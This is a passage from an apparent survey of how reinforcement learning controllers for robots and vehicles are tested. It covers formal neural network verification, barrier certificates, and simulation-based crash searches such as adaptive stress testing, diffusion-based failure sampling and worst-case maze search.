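The robot drives forward if *y* is above zero and turns otherwise. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The tester wants to prove that the robot never drives forward when *x*₁ is at most 0.2, whatever the value of *x*₂.

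In this region, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 1.4, and so does *h*₁. The difference *x*₂ − *x*₁ lies between −0.2 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 1.4 − 0 − 1.2 = 0.2. Because 0.2 is above zero, the verifier can't yet rule out driving forward. The bound is correct but loose, since it combines the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, and no single input produces both.

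Splitting the region in two solves the problem. If *x*₂ is at most 0.5, then *h*₁ is at most 0.9 and *y* is at most −0.3. If *x*₂ is at least 0.5, then *h*₂ is at least 0.3 and *y* is at most 1.4 − 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.1. Both limits are below zero, so the robot never drives forward in the region.

The verifier can also carry formulas from layer to layer instead of numbers. Here *h*₁ equals 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and *h*₂ is never less than *x*₂ − *x*₁, so

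*y* ≤ (2*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₂ − *x*₁) − 1.2 = 3*x*₁ − 1.2 ≤ −0.6

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds like this one, splits any region where they are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

If the tester asks for the same guarantee up to half a metre, the property is false. At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.5, the output is 1.5 − 0 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the robot drives forward.

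Kohli and colleagues describe their verification method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never proves a false property but sometimes fails to prove a true one, as happened with the first bound of 0.2. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such interval bounds often become useless over large regions. Repeated splitting can make a method complete, but each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 32 of them has up to 4.3 billion combinations. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the problem is NP-hard. Every known complete method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

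### Checking 780 navigation policies

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied Marabou, a complete verifier, to policies for a real robot. The robot, a wheeled Turtlebot 3 used in research and less than 20 centimetres long, wide and high, had to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 units and outputs a score for each of three actions: moving forward 5 centimetres, turning left 30 degrees or turning right 30 degrees. The robot takes the action with the highest score. The network has only 483 parameters. An earlier design used layers of 64 units, but the smaller layers were about as accurate and quicker to verify.

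Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. They kept only policies with a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training, so there was little reason to prefer one over another. They then checked six properties of each policy.

Three of the properties concern collisions. In each, one laser beam detects an obstacle between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side. All the other beams show at least 20 centimetres of free space, so the robot could turn away. The forbidden output is "forward", which would lead to a collision within two steps.

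The other three concern endless loops. The requirement that the robot eventually reaches its target is hard to express without a map, so Amir and colleagues looked for policies that keep turning on the spot. Because the robot turns by exactly the angle between two beams, six of its seven readings reappear after each turn, shifted by one position. This lets the verifier link one decision to the next without the layout of the arena. One loop alternates between right and left turns, and each of the other two is a full circle of 12 turns in one direction.

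After such a loop, the robot receives exactly the same inputs as before. Its policy is deterministic, so it will repeat the loop forever unless something around it moves. The repeated state proves that the robot would never have arrived, which a missed time limit cannot prove because the robot might only have been late.

| Property | DDQN policies that violated it | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
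| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that passed everything were trained with PPO. Collision checks usually took seconds, alternating-turn checks minutes, and full-circle checks hours. About 29 per cent of the full-circle checks reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, so the last two rows of the table may understate the number of violations.

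These results are compatible with the high success rates in training, because the verifier checks whether any bad input exists, not how often the robot would meet it. Amir and colleagues allowed every combination of readings within the stated ranges. They also reproduced collisions and loops on the physical robot, so the failures were not merely theoretical.

A gradient attack is faster than the verifier. It repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the network closer to a violation, but it found only 1,421 of the collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. Relying on the attack alone to choose policies would have made some look safer than they were.

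To choose between the two remaining policies, Amir and colleagues checked how close an obstacle straight ahead had to be before each policy would never move forward. They repeated the check with different distances until they knew the answer for each policy to within a centimetre. One policy could move forward with an obstacle just over 42 centimetres away, while the other needed 88 centimetres. They preferred the first because it takes shorter routes, and because an overcautious robot may fail to reach a target near an obstacle.

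However, passing the six checks doesn't prove that a policy never drives into an obstacle. The checks counted a collision violation only if "forward" outscored the other actions by more than a set margin. Amir and colleagues chose this margin to compare algorithms whose scores have different ranges, and it was larger than the winning margin in 75 per cent of sampled decisions. A policy could therefore choose to drive into an obstacle by a typical margin and still pass. The large margin also makes the rejections more convincing, since the 752 policies chose a collision by an unusually wide margin.

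### How large a controller can be

The Turtlebot network is tiny, and verifiers have improved since 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems on which the leading tools now compete. The largest vehicle controller among them steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its count of about 203,000 parameters includes those of an image generator, which replaces the camera and reduces the input from an image to four numbers. The verifier must prove that the output stays within a band around a simple linear formula. The organisers allow at most six hours for each set of problems.

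A better-known set, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each run.

These are the sizes and time limits of the problems posed, and a verifier may leave some unsolved. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182, but many of these involved image classifiers and other networks that don't control anything. Some of the classifiers are far larger than any of the controllers. One has 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for it cover small changes to particular photographs rather than everything a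 camera might see.

Mapping all the inputs on which a policy chooses a forbidden action is a harder task, but the map is more useful for repair than a single counterexample. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a method called PREMAP mapped 91 per cent of the dangerous inputs in 12.8 seconds. For a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, PREMAP mapped 75 per cent in 85 seconds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying neural networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

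### What a proof can miss

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. The taxiing controller could stay within its band everywhere and still leave the taxiway if the linear formula itself steers badly.

A proof also depends on its model of the world. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that no analytical model of a camera exists, so researchers use a learned substitute. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes work on emergency braking that checks every starting state in a 100 × 100 grid, together with every image the substitute can generate. The proof doesn't cover a dirty lens or low sun if the substitute never generates images with them.

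A proof about a single decision may not establish what happens over a whole episode. Suppose a verifier proves that a car always brakes fully when an obstacle is within 20 metres. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 29 metres to stop. It brakes as proved but still hits the obstacle at 11 metres per second. Conversely, a policy may respond dangerously to some input but never reach a state where it receives that input.

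Teams of agents add another difficulty. Marzari and colleagues define a team's failure as a violation by at least one of its members, which lets a verifier check each agent separately, but they don't say when separate checks are enough. Such checks would miss the failure when two robots each follow the rule "enter the doorway only if it is empty" but enter from opposite sides at the same moment and block each other.

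Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. They want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that can be checked independently.

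### Proofs about whole episodes

Researchers have developed several ways to extend proofs beyond one decision. The most direct is to combine the policy with a model of how the vehicle moves. The verifier starts with a box of possible states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from there for a set number of steps. If no box touches a wall, the vehicle can't crash within those steps.

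Each box is usually too large, and the excess compounds. If every step makes the box 10 per cent too wide, after 50 steps it is 117 times as wide as it should be. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, says that this limits such methods to episodes of finite length. The systems in these studies are also small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its method on a simplified car with four state variables and an aircraft with six. The controller in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) has only 77 parameters.

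A barrier certificate avoids the accumulation. It defines a set of states that contains no crash, and the verifier proves that the policy's action in any of these states leads to a state that is also in the set. A vehicle that starts in the set then stays in it, however long it drives. For the braking car, the set could contain every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. A similar proof for reaching a goal uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The verifier proves that the function decreases with every step, so a robot that starts close enough to the goal will converge to it.

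A proof about one decision can cover a whole episode if it proves the right property. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a proof that certain actions keep a system safe indefinitely. It turns this into a condition on single decisions, and any network that meets the condition has the same guarantee. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. This answers the objection about single decisions, but not the one about the model of the world.

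The 2026 competition includes certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another problem concerns the stability of a drone whose physics the researchers approximated with a small neural network. A proof about the modeled drone applies to the real one only as far as the approximation is accurate.

A run-time monitor can address some of this remaining uncertainty. Marzari and colleagues describe shields, which check each action the policy proposes and change or reject it if unsafe. They add that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small settings with a limited number of distinct states. A monitor could also check the assumptions behind a proof, for instance by comparing the car's actual braking with the assumed 7 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 2, the stopping distance from 20 metres per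 second grows from 29 metres to 100, so the monitor has to detect the ice while the car still has 100 metres in which to stop.

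## Searching for crashes in simulation

A search for crashes requires only a simulator in which the agent can run, whereas a proof requires a network small enough to analyse and a mathematical model of the vehicle. Testers can therefore search for crashes in a complete driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human. But finding no crash doesn't show that none exists. Testers also need clues about where to look, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes provides very few.

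### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues found these clues in earlier versions of the agent, which reinforcement learning produces during training and which fail far more often than the final version. For each training episode, they recorded the initial condition, how far training had progressed and whether the episode ended in failure. For the humanoid, a simulated human body, they also recorded how much random noise was added to the agent's actions to make it explore. They then trained a second network, the failure predictor, on these records to estimate the chance of failure for any initial condition. The records cover only the last 150,000 training episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, because the agents failed very often before that.

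To find a crash, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks, scores them all with the predictor and runs the agent only on the track with the highest score. If the agent survives, the tester repeats the process with 1,000 new tracks. (For the humanoid, each round uses 10,000 starting poses.) The tracks are redrawn each time because a single track with a wrongly high score could otherwise hold up the search forever. With ten times as many candidates per round, the median search was 1.7 times faster for driving and 2.4 times faster for the humanoid. With a tenth as many, it was more than four times slower.

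The weaker versions are necessary because the final agent provides too few failures to learn from. In the median case, a test as long as the humanoid's whole training would produce only two or three falls. Uesato and colleagues explain the advantage of weaker versions with an idealised case in which the chance of failure is a product:

*f*(*x*, *θ*) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(*θ*)

Here *g* measures how hard the initial condition *x* is, and *h* measures how weak the version *θ* of the agent is. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples for learning *g*. The value of *h* for the final agent remains hard to learn, but an error in it only multiplies every prediction by the same number. That doesn't change which track has the highest score or the proportions in which importance sampling tests the tracks.

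The method doesn't work if the final agent fails in different ways from earlier versions. Suppose the earlier versions take hairpins too fast, while the final one has learned to brake for hairpins but weaves on long, gentle curves. The predictor would give hairpins the highest scores, even though the final agent would drive them safely.

An agent sometimes stops failing in conditions that made it fail earlier in training. As a simpler alternative, Uesato and colleagues reran each agent on the exact conditions that had caused failures during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents now stayed upright from all of the old starting poses, so the search switched to random poses and needed 220,000 episodes. Rerunning old failures didn't help for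 driving. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks the test could include, and none of them caused another crash.

The failure predictor did much better, because it can recognise new conditions that resemble the old failures.

| Goal | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First crash in driving (median of five agents) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
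| First fall of the humanoid (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure probability in driving, within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure probability of the humanoid, within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a first failure by a factor of 65 to 250 in driving and 2,100 to 3,800 for the humanoid, depending on the agent. In the median case, random testing took 2.7 hours to find a crash and 77 hours to find a fall. With the predictor, finding a crash took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, and finding a fall took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training.

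The savings are smaller for estimating the failure probability, because a search can stop after one failure, whereas an accurate estimate needs runs from every region where failures happen. The last two rows of the table show how many episodes it took before 95 per cent of repeated estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, which came from a much longer random test. This agreement is good evidence that the predictor didn't miss a major kind of failure in these two tasks, though the same check wouldn't be possible with a real car.

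Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent. After about 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so a tester would have had to pick among them at random. In a separate test of 160,000 episodes per version, all but two of the 50 fell at least once, so most of the 36 had just been lucky. Using the predictor, the researchers quickly identified the weak versions and chose one more than three times as reliable as one picked after random testing.

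### Training a second agent to cause the crash

The failure predictor only chooses how an episode begins. On a real road, much of the danger develops later, such as when a pedestrian changes pace or a sensor gives a wrong distance. In adaptive stress testing, a second learner, the adversary, controls these disturbances at every time step and is rewarded for causing a crash. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents the method as a way to find the most likely path to a failure and applies it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

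The reward has to make the adversary prefer likely crashes to far-fetched ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulate a car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how far the car's sensors misjudge their positions and speeds. Its reward depends on what happens:

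- If the car hits a pedestrian or comes too close, the reward is 0.
- If time runs out first, the reward is −10,000, minus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian.
- At every other time step, the adversary pays a penalty that grows with how unusual its disturbance is.

The large penalty makes causing a crash the priority, and the distance term guides the adversary while it hasn't yet found one. The small penalties then favour some crashes over others. If the penalty for a disturbance with probability *p* is −log *p*, the penalties over an episode add up to minus the logarithm of the product of all the probabilities. The crash with the smallest total penalty is therefore the most probable one. A disturbance with a chance of one in 100 costs as much as two disturbances with a chance of one in ten. (Corso and colleagues use a related measure of how unusual each disturbance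 is.)

The simulator only has to restart, advance by one step and report whether a failure has occurred, so the tester doesn't need to see inside the driving system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. It reports that an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures, and did so more efficiently, than one that used tree search. This approach still needed a separate search for every starting situation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a new solver designed to avoid this. Lee also describes a variant that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. A developer could use it to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

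The main weakness of adaptive stress testing is that it tends to find the same crash repeatedly. Corso and colleagues tried it on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and collected 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car. When they added a reward for failures that differed from those already found, the adversary produced 15 failures of the same kind, 4 in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely.

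Diffusion-based failure sampling tries to avoid this repetition. A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample resembling its training data by removing the noise in small steps. In this method, each sample is a whole sequence of disturbances. The tester runs random sequences, measures how close each came to a crash, and trains the model on the least safe ones. The model then generates new sequences, and the process repeats. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) argues that such a model can represent several kinds of failure at once. It says simpler probability distributions can't do this, and learned optimisers tend to converge on one kind.

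Like the reward for adaptive stress testing, this process relies on a graded measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no failure indicator. They argue that classical rare-event methods, which also improve a graded score step by step, would not have worked well on their tasks.

### A commercial truck planner

Until recently, researchers had tried the two methods mainly on simple driving programs, which crash far more easily than commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the planner of an autonomous truck made by Torc Robotics. The company supported the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

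In the main scene, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The assumed errors along the road have a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the vehicle, so at 50 metres the truck typically misjudges the distance by about 2 metres. Sideways errors are much smaller.

After training each method for 1,000 episodes, Warner and colleagues compared them with random testing.

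| Method | Episodes | Episodes ending in a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 95 per cent | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 9 (3 per cent) | $0.52 |

The planner is clearly better than a simple one, since a standard car-following model crashed in 40 per cent of random episodes. But 2,000 episodes without a crash are still compatible, by the 3/*n* rule, with a crash in about one in 670. The two searches found crashes for cents, without days of further random testing.

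The 95 per cent reflects the adversary more than the truck. While choosing the settings, Warner and colleagues tried four learning rates for the adversary against the same planner. The adversary caused a crash in 96 per cent of its training episodes at the two middle rates, but in only 3 per cent at the highest and the lowest. A tester with a badly tuned adversary could easily conclude that an unsafe planner is safe.

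Adaptive stress testing also failed at its main purpose, finding the most probable crash. The sensor errors it generated had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling. If these are natural logarithms, the typical sequence of errors was about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as probable with diffusion-based sampling, although part of the gap could come from differences in episode length. Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion-based crashes were about as probable as ordinary random episodes, which makes nine of them more worrying than hundreds of crashes that depend on errors a working sensor would almost never make.

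To help engineers find the cause, Warner and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which summarizes many sequences by the few patterns that vary most across them. Grouping the results gave three patterns, which they call "eigenfailures". Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors, and the moments just before the collision mattered most.

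They then added the three patterns to the truck's perception directly, without the adversary, and report that this caused crashes in every scene they tried, but don't say how many scenes they tried. They also report that the trained adversary caused a crash in all 100 episodes when they increased the distance at which the vehicles merged by 5 metres, and in all 100 when they reduced it by 5 metres. Both scenes are very similar to the original, so this is only modest evidence that the failures are general.

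The patterns are also an incomplete diagnosis. The first three components account for only 40 per cent of the variation, and the patterns include a rightward error before the collision that wasn't needed to cause it. The adversary had added this error while optimising its reward. An engineer who took the pattern literally might try to correct a sensor error that didn't cause the crash.

This study disturbed only the perceived position of one vehicle, but a perception system can also miss a vehicle completely. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six kinds of perception error in 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. Injecting errors raised the share of crossings that ended in a crash from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, roughly tripling the odds.

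Missed vehicles raised the odds 5.2-fold and blind regions 4.9-fold. The factor was 2.5 for errors in the angle at which the car perceived other vehicles, 2.2 for phantom vehicles and 1.8 for delayed information. Shifting the perceived vehicles in a straight line had the smallest effect, a factor of about 1.5, which could be due to chance.

Each side had thousands of runs, so the overall increase is well established for this simulation. The factors for real cars could be very different, because Nascimento and colleagues chose how often and how strongly to inject each error, and their deliberately simple controller only looks for gaps in the crossing traffic. But if missed vehicles are as dangerous for the truck as they were here, a search that only shifts positions would overlook some of the worst failures.

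### Testing around near misses

Most episodes in a simulator end without a crash, but some come close. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses these near misses as starting points in the search for crashes. Its tool, Foresee, records an episode without a crash and looks for moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian came near the car or crossed its path. It also checks whether small changes in the car's speed or direction would have brought the two dangerously close. It ranks these moments by risk, cuts out a few seconds around each and reruns them with small changes, such as a different model of vehicle or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

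The main experiment tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both systems steer using camera and laser data. Naziri and Stocco started with 120 city routes and removed those each system already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. They repeated the tests three times and averaged the results. In the best configuration for InterFuser, Foresee selected up to four risky moments per route, extracted a ten-second clip around each and ran four variants of each clip.

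This produced 94 crashes for InterFuser from 274 risky moments. Naziri and Stocco describe this as a failure rate of 34 per cent, but each moment had several variants, so only about 8 per cent of individual runs ended in a crash. An exhaustive search, which tested a clip around every second of every route, found 233 crashes in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 40 per cent as many in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time. The exhaustive search used overlapping clips, so it may have counted the same dangerous moment several times, and Foresee may have found more than 40 per cent of the distinct dangerous moments.

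Foresee's advantage depended heavily on the driving system. For InterFuser, clips around random points produced 33 crashes, and a rival tool that looks for unfamiliar camera images produced 65. For Transfuser, random points produced 21 crashes, the rival tool 23 and Foresee 28, and Foresee's statistical effect over random selection was very small. The headline figure of 129 per cent more failures than random selection combines both systems, so InterFuser accounts for most of it.

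Foresee also found failures in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that has separate modules for tasks such as planning and control. In 144 test cases, it found 25 crashes and five instances of the vehicle getting stuck. In 21 of the crashes, Apollo hit an object such as a wall, a pole or a bench. Naziri and Stocco trace these crashes to Apollo's reaction when a nearby vehicle intrudes on its lane. Apollo plans a sharp swerve, its steering begins to swing from side to side, and the swings can grow until it leaves the lane. This explanation is more useful to developers than a crash count because it identifies which parts of the software to examine.

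### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A pedestrian who walks into a stationary car can trigger the failure indicator, but no change to the driving system would have prevented that. To exclude these cases, Corso and colleagues counted a crash only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum distance between a car travelling at speed *v*₁ and a car ahead of it travelling at *v*₂:

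*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*b*)

Here *ρ* is the response time of the car behind, *a* is how hard it might accelerate before responding, and *b* is how hard either car can brake. The general rule allows the two cars different braking limits. A car that gets closer than *d* must brake properly, or it shares the blame for a crash.

In most of the crashes found with this rule in the reward, the car behaved improperly during more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor errors kept it from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash.

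But the verdict depends on the values assumed. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car responds without delay. In their two-car scene, the second car starts at 12.5 metres per second, 17 metres behind a car travelling at 11.1. With their values for acceleration and braking, the second car needs a gap of only 2.4 metres. A response time of one second would increase that to 17.3 metres, so the car would already be too close when the episode begins. Corso and colleagues warn industrial users to choose these values carefully, because they affect which failures the search finds.

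Warner and colleagues use a simpler test. They call a crash unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. By that standard, four of the nine crashes from diffusion-based sampling were unavoidable and the other five were the planner's fault.

This test favours the planner, because it would class a crash as unavoidable even if the truck could have braked gently but waited too long. The braking required equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the remaining gap, so it rises as the gap shrinks. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the truck needs to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared with 20 metres left, but at 10 with only 5 metres left. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had dropped below the warning level of 1.5 seconds about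 two seconds earlier. The truck may therefore have had time to prevent some of the four crashes.

A more direct test would put a careful reference driver in the same situation. Uesato and colleagues had a similar reference for the humanoid, a separately trained agent that had stayed upright from every starting pose. In traffic, the reference driver would have to face the same sensor errors as the system under test, because almost anyone could avoid a vehicle whose position they knew exactly.

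### How realistic the disturbances are

Even an avoidable crash matters little if the events leading up to it would never happen. Naziri and Stocco argue that their tests are realistic because they keep the original traffic, change only the vehicles nearest to the car and stay within the simulator's limits. But Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from the full range the simulator accepts, so the changes can be larger than the "slight" ones they describe. This might explain why 181 of the 291 failures that Foresee found on four further maps were side collisions, since a neighbouring vehicle that suddenly steers sideways is likely to cause one.

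Naziri and Stocco also checked whether Foresee had only picked situations that were obviously dangerous. They used a statistical model to predict the crashes from the time to collision, the distance and the relative speed in the original episode. At most 41 per cent of the predicted crashes happened, and in one scenario crashes occurred even where the vehicles had been more than 150 metres apart. They conclude that the failures come from subtle combinations of conditions. The result shows that the original situations were often harmless, but the altered traffic could still be implausible.

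The truck study disturbs only the truck's perception of the other vehicle, not that vehicle's behaviour, so it avoids the problem of keeping traffic realistic. Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor errors rather than measuring them. They treat these errors as the worst that a specification would allow, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to test a planner before the final sensors exist, but it works only if smaller errors are always safer and the real errors resemble the assumed ones in other respects. Adding up a separate log-probability for each time step treats the errors as independent, but a badly mounted sensor can be wrong in the same direction for an entire trip. The model would give such a steady error an extremely low probability, even though it might be one of the more common faults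 in a real fleet.

Many researchers are working on making simulators more realistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classifies 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Fifty of these studies deal with the realism of simulated traffic and 56 with the realism of camera images. Some replace scripted traffic with simulated drivers trained on recordings of real ones, and others reconstruct scenes from driving logs or crash reports. Adaptive stress testing depends on estimates of how probable each crash is, and more realistic traffic would improve those estimates too.

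### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that don't happen in reality, or false confidence, when it is more forgiving than reality and misses failures that would happen there. They cite evidence that only some of the failures found in simulation may recur on the corresponding physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system.

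There is little direct evidence on whether the crashes in this section would also happen outside simulation. Warner and colleagues say they didn't explore the gap between simulation and reality, and Naziri and Stocco acknowledge that their results may not apply to other simulators or driving systems. Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on their physical robot, but a slow robot with seven distance readings is much easier to simulate than a truck on a highway.

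Other studies often compare simulation with reality, but usually only in part. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues classify, 132 directly compare a simulated result with its real counterpart. Only 61 use more than one type of measure (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). Showing that simulated camera images look almost exactly like real ones doesn't establish that the simulated car crashes in the same places as the real one.

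Simulated tests can be useful without predicting real crash rates. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built on CARLA, pairs each unfamiliar driving situation with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, then compares how the driving system performs on the two. It doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads, but a simulator flaw that affects both situations equally can't explain a difference in performance. The comparison could still mislead if the simulator draws an unfamiliar object badly, because a system might then hit an object that it would recognise on a real road.

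A developer can also repeat an individual crash scene with a real vehicle. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car or truck drives while a computer simulates some or all of its surroundings, so nobody is in danger if it hits a virtual car. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 28 studies that do this on the road. Such a test could show whether the real truck brakes and steers as the simulator assumed in the nine crashes from diffusion-based sampling. Finding out whether the truck's real sensors ever make the errors that caused those crashes would require recordings from ordinary driving.

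## Agents that fail to get through a maze

When an agent fails to get through a maze, a short conventional program can show whether the maze was solvable by looking for the shortest path to the goal. Failures in driving can be harder to judge, since testers can disagree about whether any driver could have avoided a simulated truck crash. Mazes are also easy to change one wall at a time, so researchers can look for the features that make an agent fail.

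### Altering a maze until the agent gets lost

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2018) is the central study. Its agents explored computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view, a task on which reinforcement learning agents had recently matched human players on average. Ruderman and colleagues looked for mazes on which the agents do badly.

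Kohli and colleagues describe the search as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. "Derivative-free" means that the search has no formula for how moving a wall changes the reward, so it has to try changes and keep those that make the agent do worse. In its simplest form, such a search repeats three steps:

1. Run the agent several times on each candidate maze and average its reward.
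2. Keep the mazes with the lowest averages.
3. Make new candidates by changing some of their walls, without cutting off the goal.

The repeated runs are necessary because an agent can get lost through bad luck. If it fails on a maze one time in ten, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing five times in a row, so a few repeats are enough to recognise a maze it hardly ever solves. Unlike the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, this search needs no records from the agent's training, but it runs several episodes on every candidate maze.

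The search found mazes on which the agents failed to reach the goal, including some that look surprisingly simple. According to Kohli and colleagues, the agents rarely fail on most mazes but almost always fail on a small fraction of them, and random sampling almost never draws one of these.

The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the agents probably did not fail because the mazes were too intricate. Failures in mazes with fewer walls are also easier to diagnose, because there are fewer possible causes to examine.

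Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes that defeat one agent tend to defeat others, even those with significantly different architectures. The cause is probably something the agents share, such as the mazes they trained on, because random weak spots in each network would rarely coincide. For example, a generator that mostly produces winding corridors would give an agent little practice in open spaces, so a maze with few walls would be unfamiliar to it even if a person would find the maze easy.

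If removing walls creates mazes that the generator would never produce, failures on them do not add to *p*, the probability of failure on the generator's mazes. They might still matter a great deal in a real building, since its layout does not come from the generator.

### Agents that memorise their training mazes

Agents may fail to get through a maze because they have memorised particular mazes instead of learning to solve mazes in general. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using two-dimensional grid mazes where an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on a separate set. The highest possible reward in every maze was 2.1.

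The best agents reached the optimal training reward of 2.1 in every case, however many mazes they had trained on, so their training scores didn't show which would do better on new mazes. Their test rewards varied widely, rising with the number of training mazes and falling as the mazes became harder. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new mazes of every type.

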